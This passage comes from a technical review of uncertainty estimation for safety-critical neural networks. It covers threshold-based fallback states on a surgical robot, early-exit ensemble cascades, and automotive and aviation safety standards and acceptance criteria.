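Sun and colleagues use two thresholds to give the robot an intermediate option. Low uncertainty means normal operation, medium uncertainty triggers a warning and a degraded state, and high uncertainty stops the robot. With four channels missing, the system treated 69% of predictions as normal, and 98.5% of these had an acceptably small error. Including predictions from the degraded state raised coverage to 82% but lowered the share with an acceptably small error to 92.3%.

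The second figure combines both states, so it doesn't show how unreliable the degraded state is. If both percentages use the same error limit, the additional 13% of predictions had a small error only about 59% of the time. A robot in the degraded state would therefore need to be much more careful, for example by moving more slowly or pressing less hard.

Sun and colleagues tested the system in a live pig and broke fibres at the connector during the experiment. The robot stayed in the normal state with two channels lost, entered the degraded state with four and stopped with six. This is a more realistic test of a fallback than most, but it covers only one sensor, and they note that every sensor needs its own thresholds.

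### Extra computation for doubtful cases

A system can reduce the computation an ensemble needs by running all of its networks only when necessary. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) tests such a cascade. The system accepts the first network's prediction if its certainty value is high enough. Otherwise it runs another network, averages the outputs and checks again, until the value is high enough or no networks remain. The paper reports that cascades were more accurate than single networks at every level of computation, but that full ensembles were a poor choice when little computation was available.

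This design uses the most computation on inputs it will probably reject anyway. If the final threshold is 0.9 and the first network gives a certainty value of 0.2, four more networks are unlikely to change the decision. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) therefore proposes passing on only the inputs whose values fall in a window around the threshold. The system immediately accepts predictions above the window and rejects those below it. In tests, this gave a better trade-off between computation and the quality of uncertainty estimates than a larger single network did.

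If 15% of inputs fall in the window and each needs four more passes, the average is 1 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.6 passes per input, compared with 5 for the full ensemble. The worst case is still five passes, and a car must be able to wait that long. Difficult inputs also tend to arrive together, for example when the car drives into fog, so the average can rise just when time is short.

A cascade can't correct an error that the first network makes with high certainty, because the other networks never process the image. Such errors are the most dangerous, and catching them is a main reason for using an ensemble. A cascade therefore suits applications where most errors have certainty values near the threshold. The designer can check this on labelled data by counting the first network's errors with certainty above the window. The risk bound must also come from testing the complete cascade, since its accepted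 predictions come from different stages.

These experiments support using a check that takes little compute before running an ensemble, but they don't test Henne and colleagues' proposal to combine an ensemble with learned confidence.

### Safety standards and acceptance criteria

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Aravantinos and Schlicht apply its rules for hardware faults to neural networks by analogy, which the standard does not require. Another road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality. According to Grewal and colleagues, it identifies unfamiliar external conditions and uncertain internal ones as causes of failure in automated driving. Uncertainty estimates should help in these situations, but identifying the causes of failure does not specify how to measure or limit uncertainty.

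*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) outlines early guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The guidance's main components were trustworthiness analysis, assurance of the data and training process, explainability and safety risk mitigation. The outline does not include a required calibration error or rejection rate. Valentin's framework adds tests of calibration within subgroups, because a model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated under particular conditions.

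Developers therefore have to turn general safety goals into testable criteria. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) proposes writing each criterion as a type of data, a measure and a limit. One criterion for a car might be "pedestrians at night, selective risk, below 0.1%". The paper also recommends that the uncertainty estimate should work over a wider range of conditions than the network itself, since it has to signal when conditions are beyond what the network can handle.

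In one example, a factory wants fewer than 1 in 10,000 products to leave with an undetected defect. This requirement is a limit on the remaining error rate (RER), where only defective products that pass as good count as errors. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit, the factory would have to independently inspect about 30,000 randomly chosen products and find no such errors.
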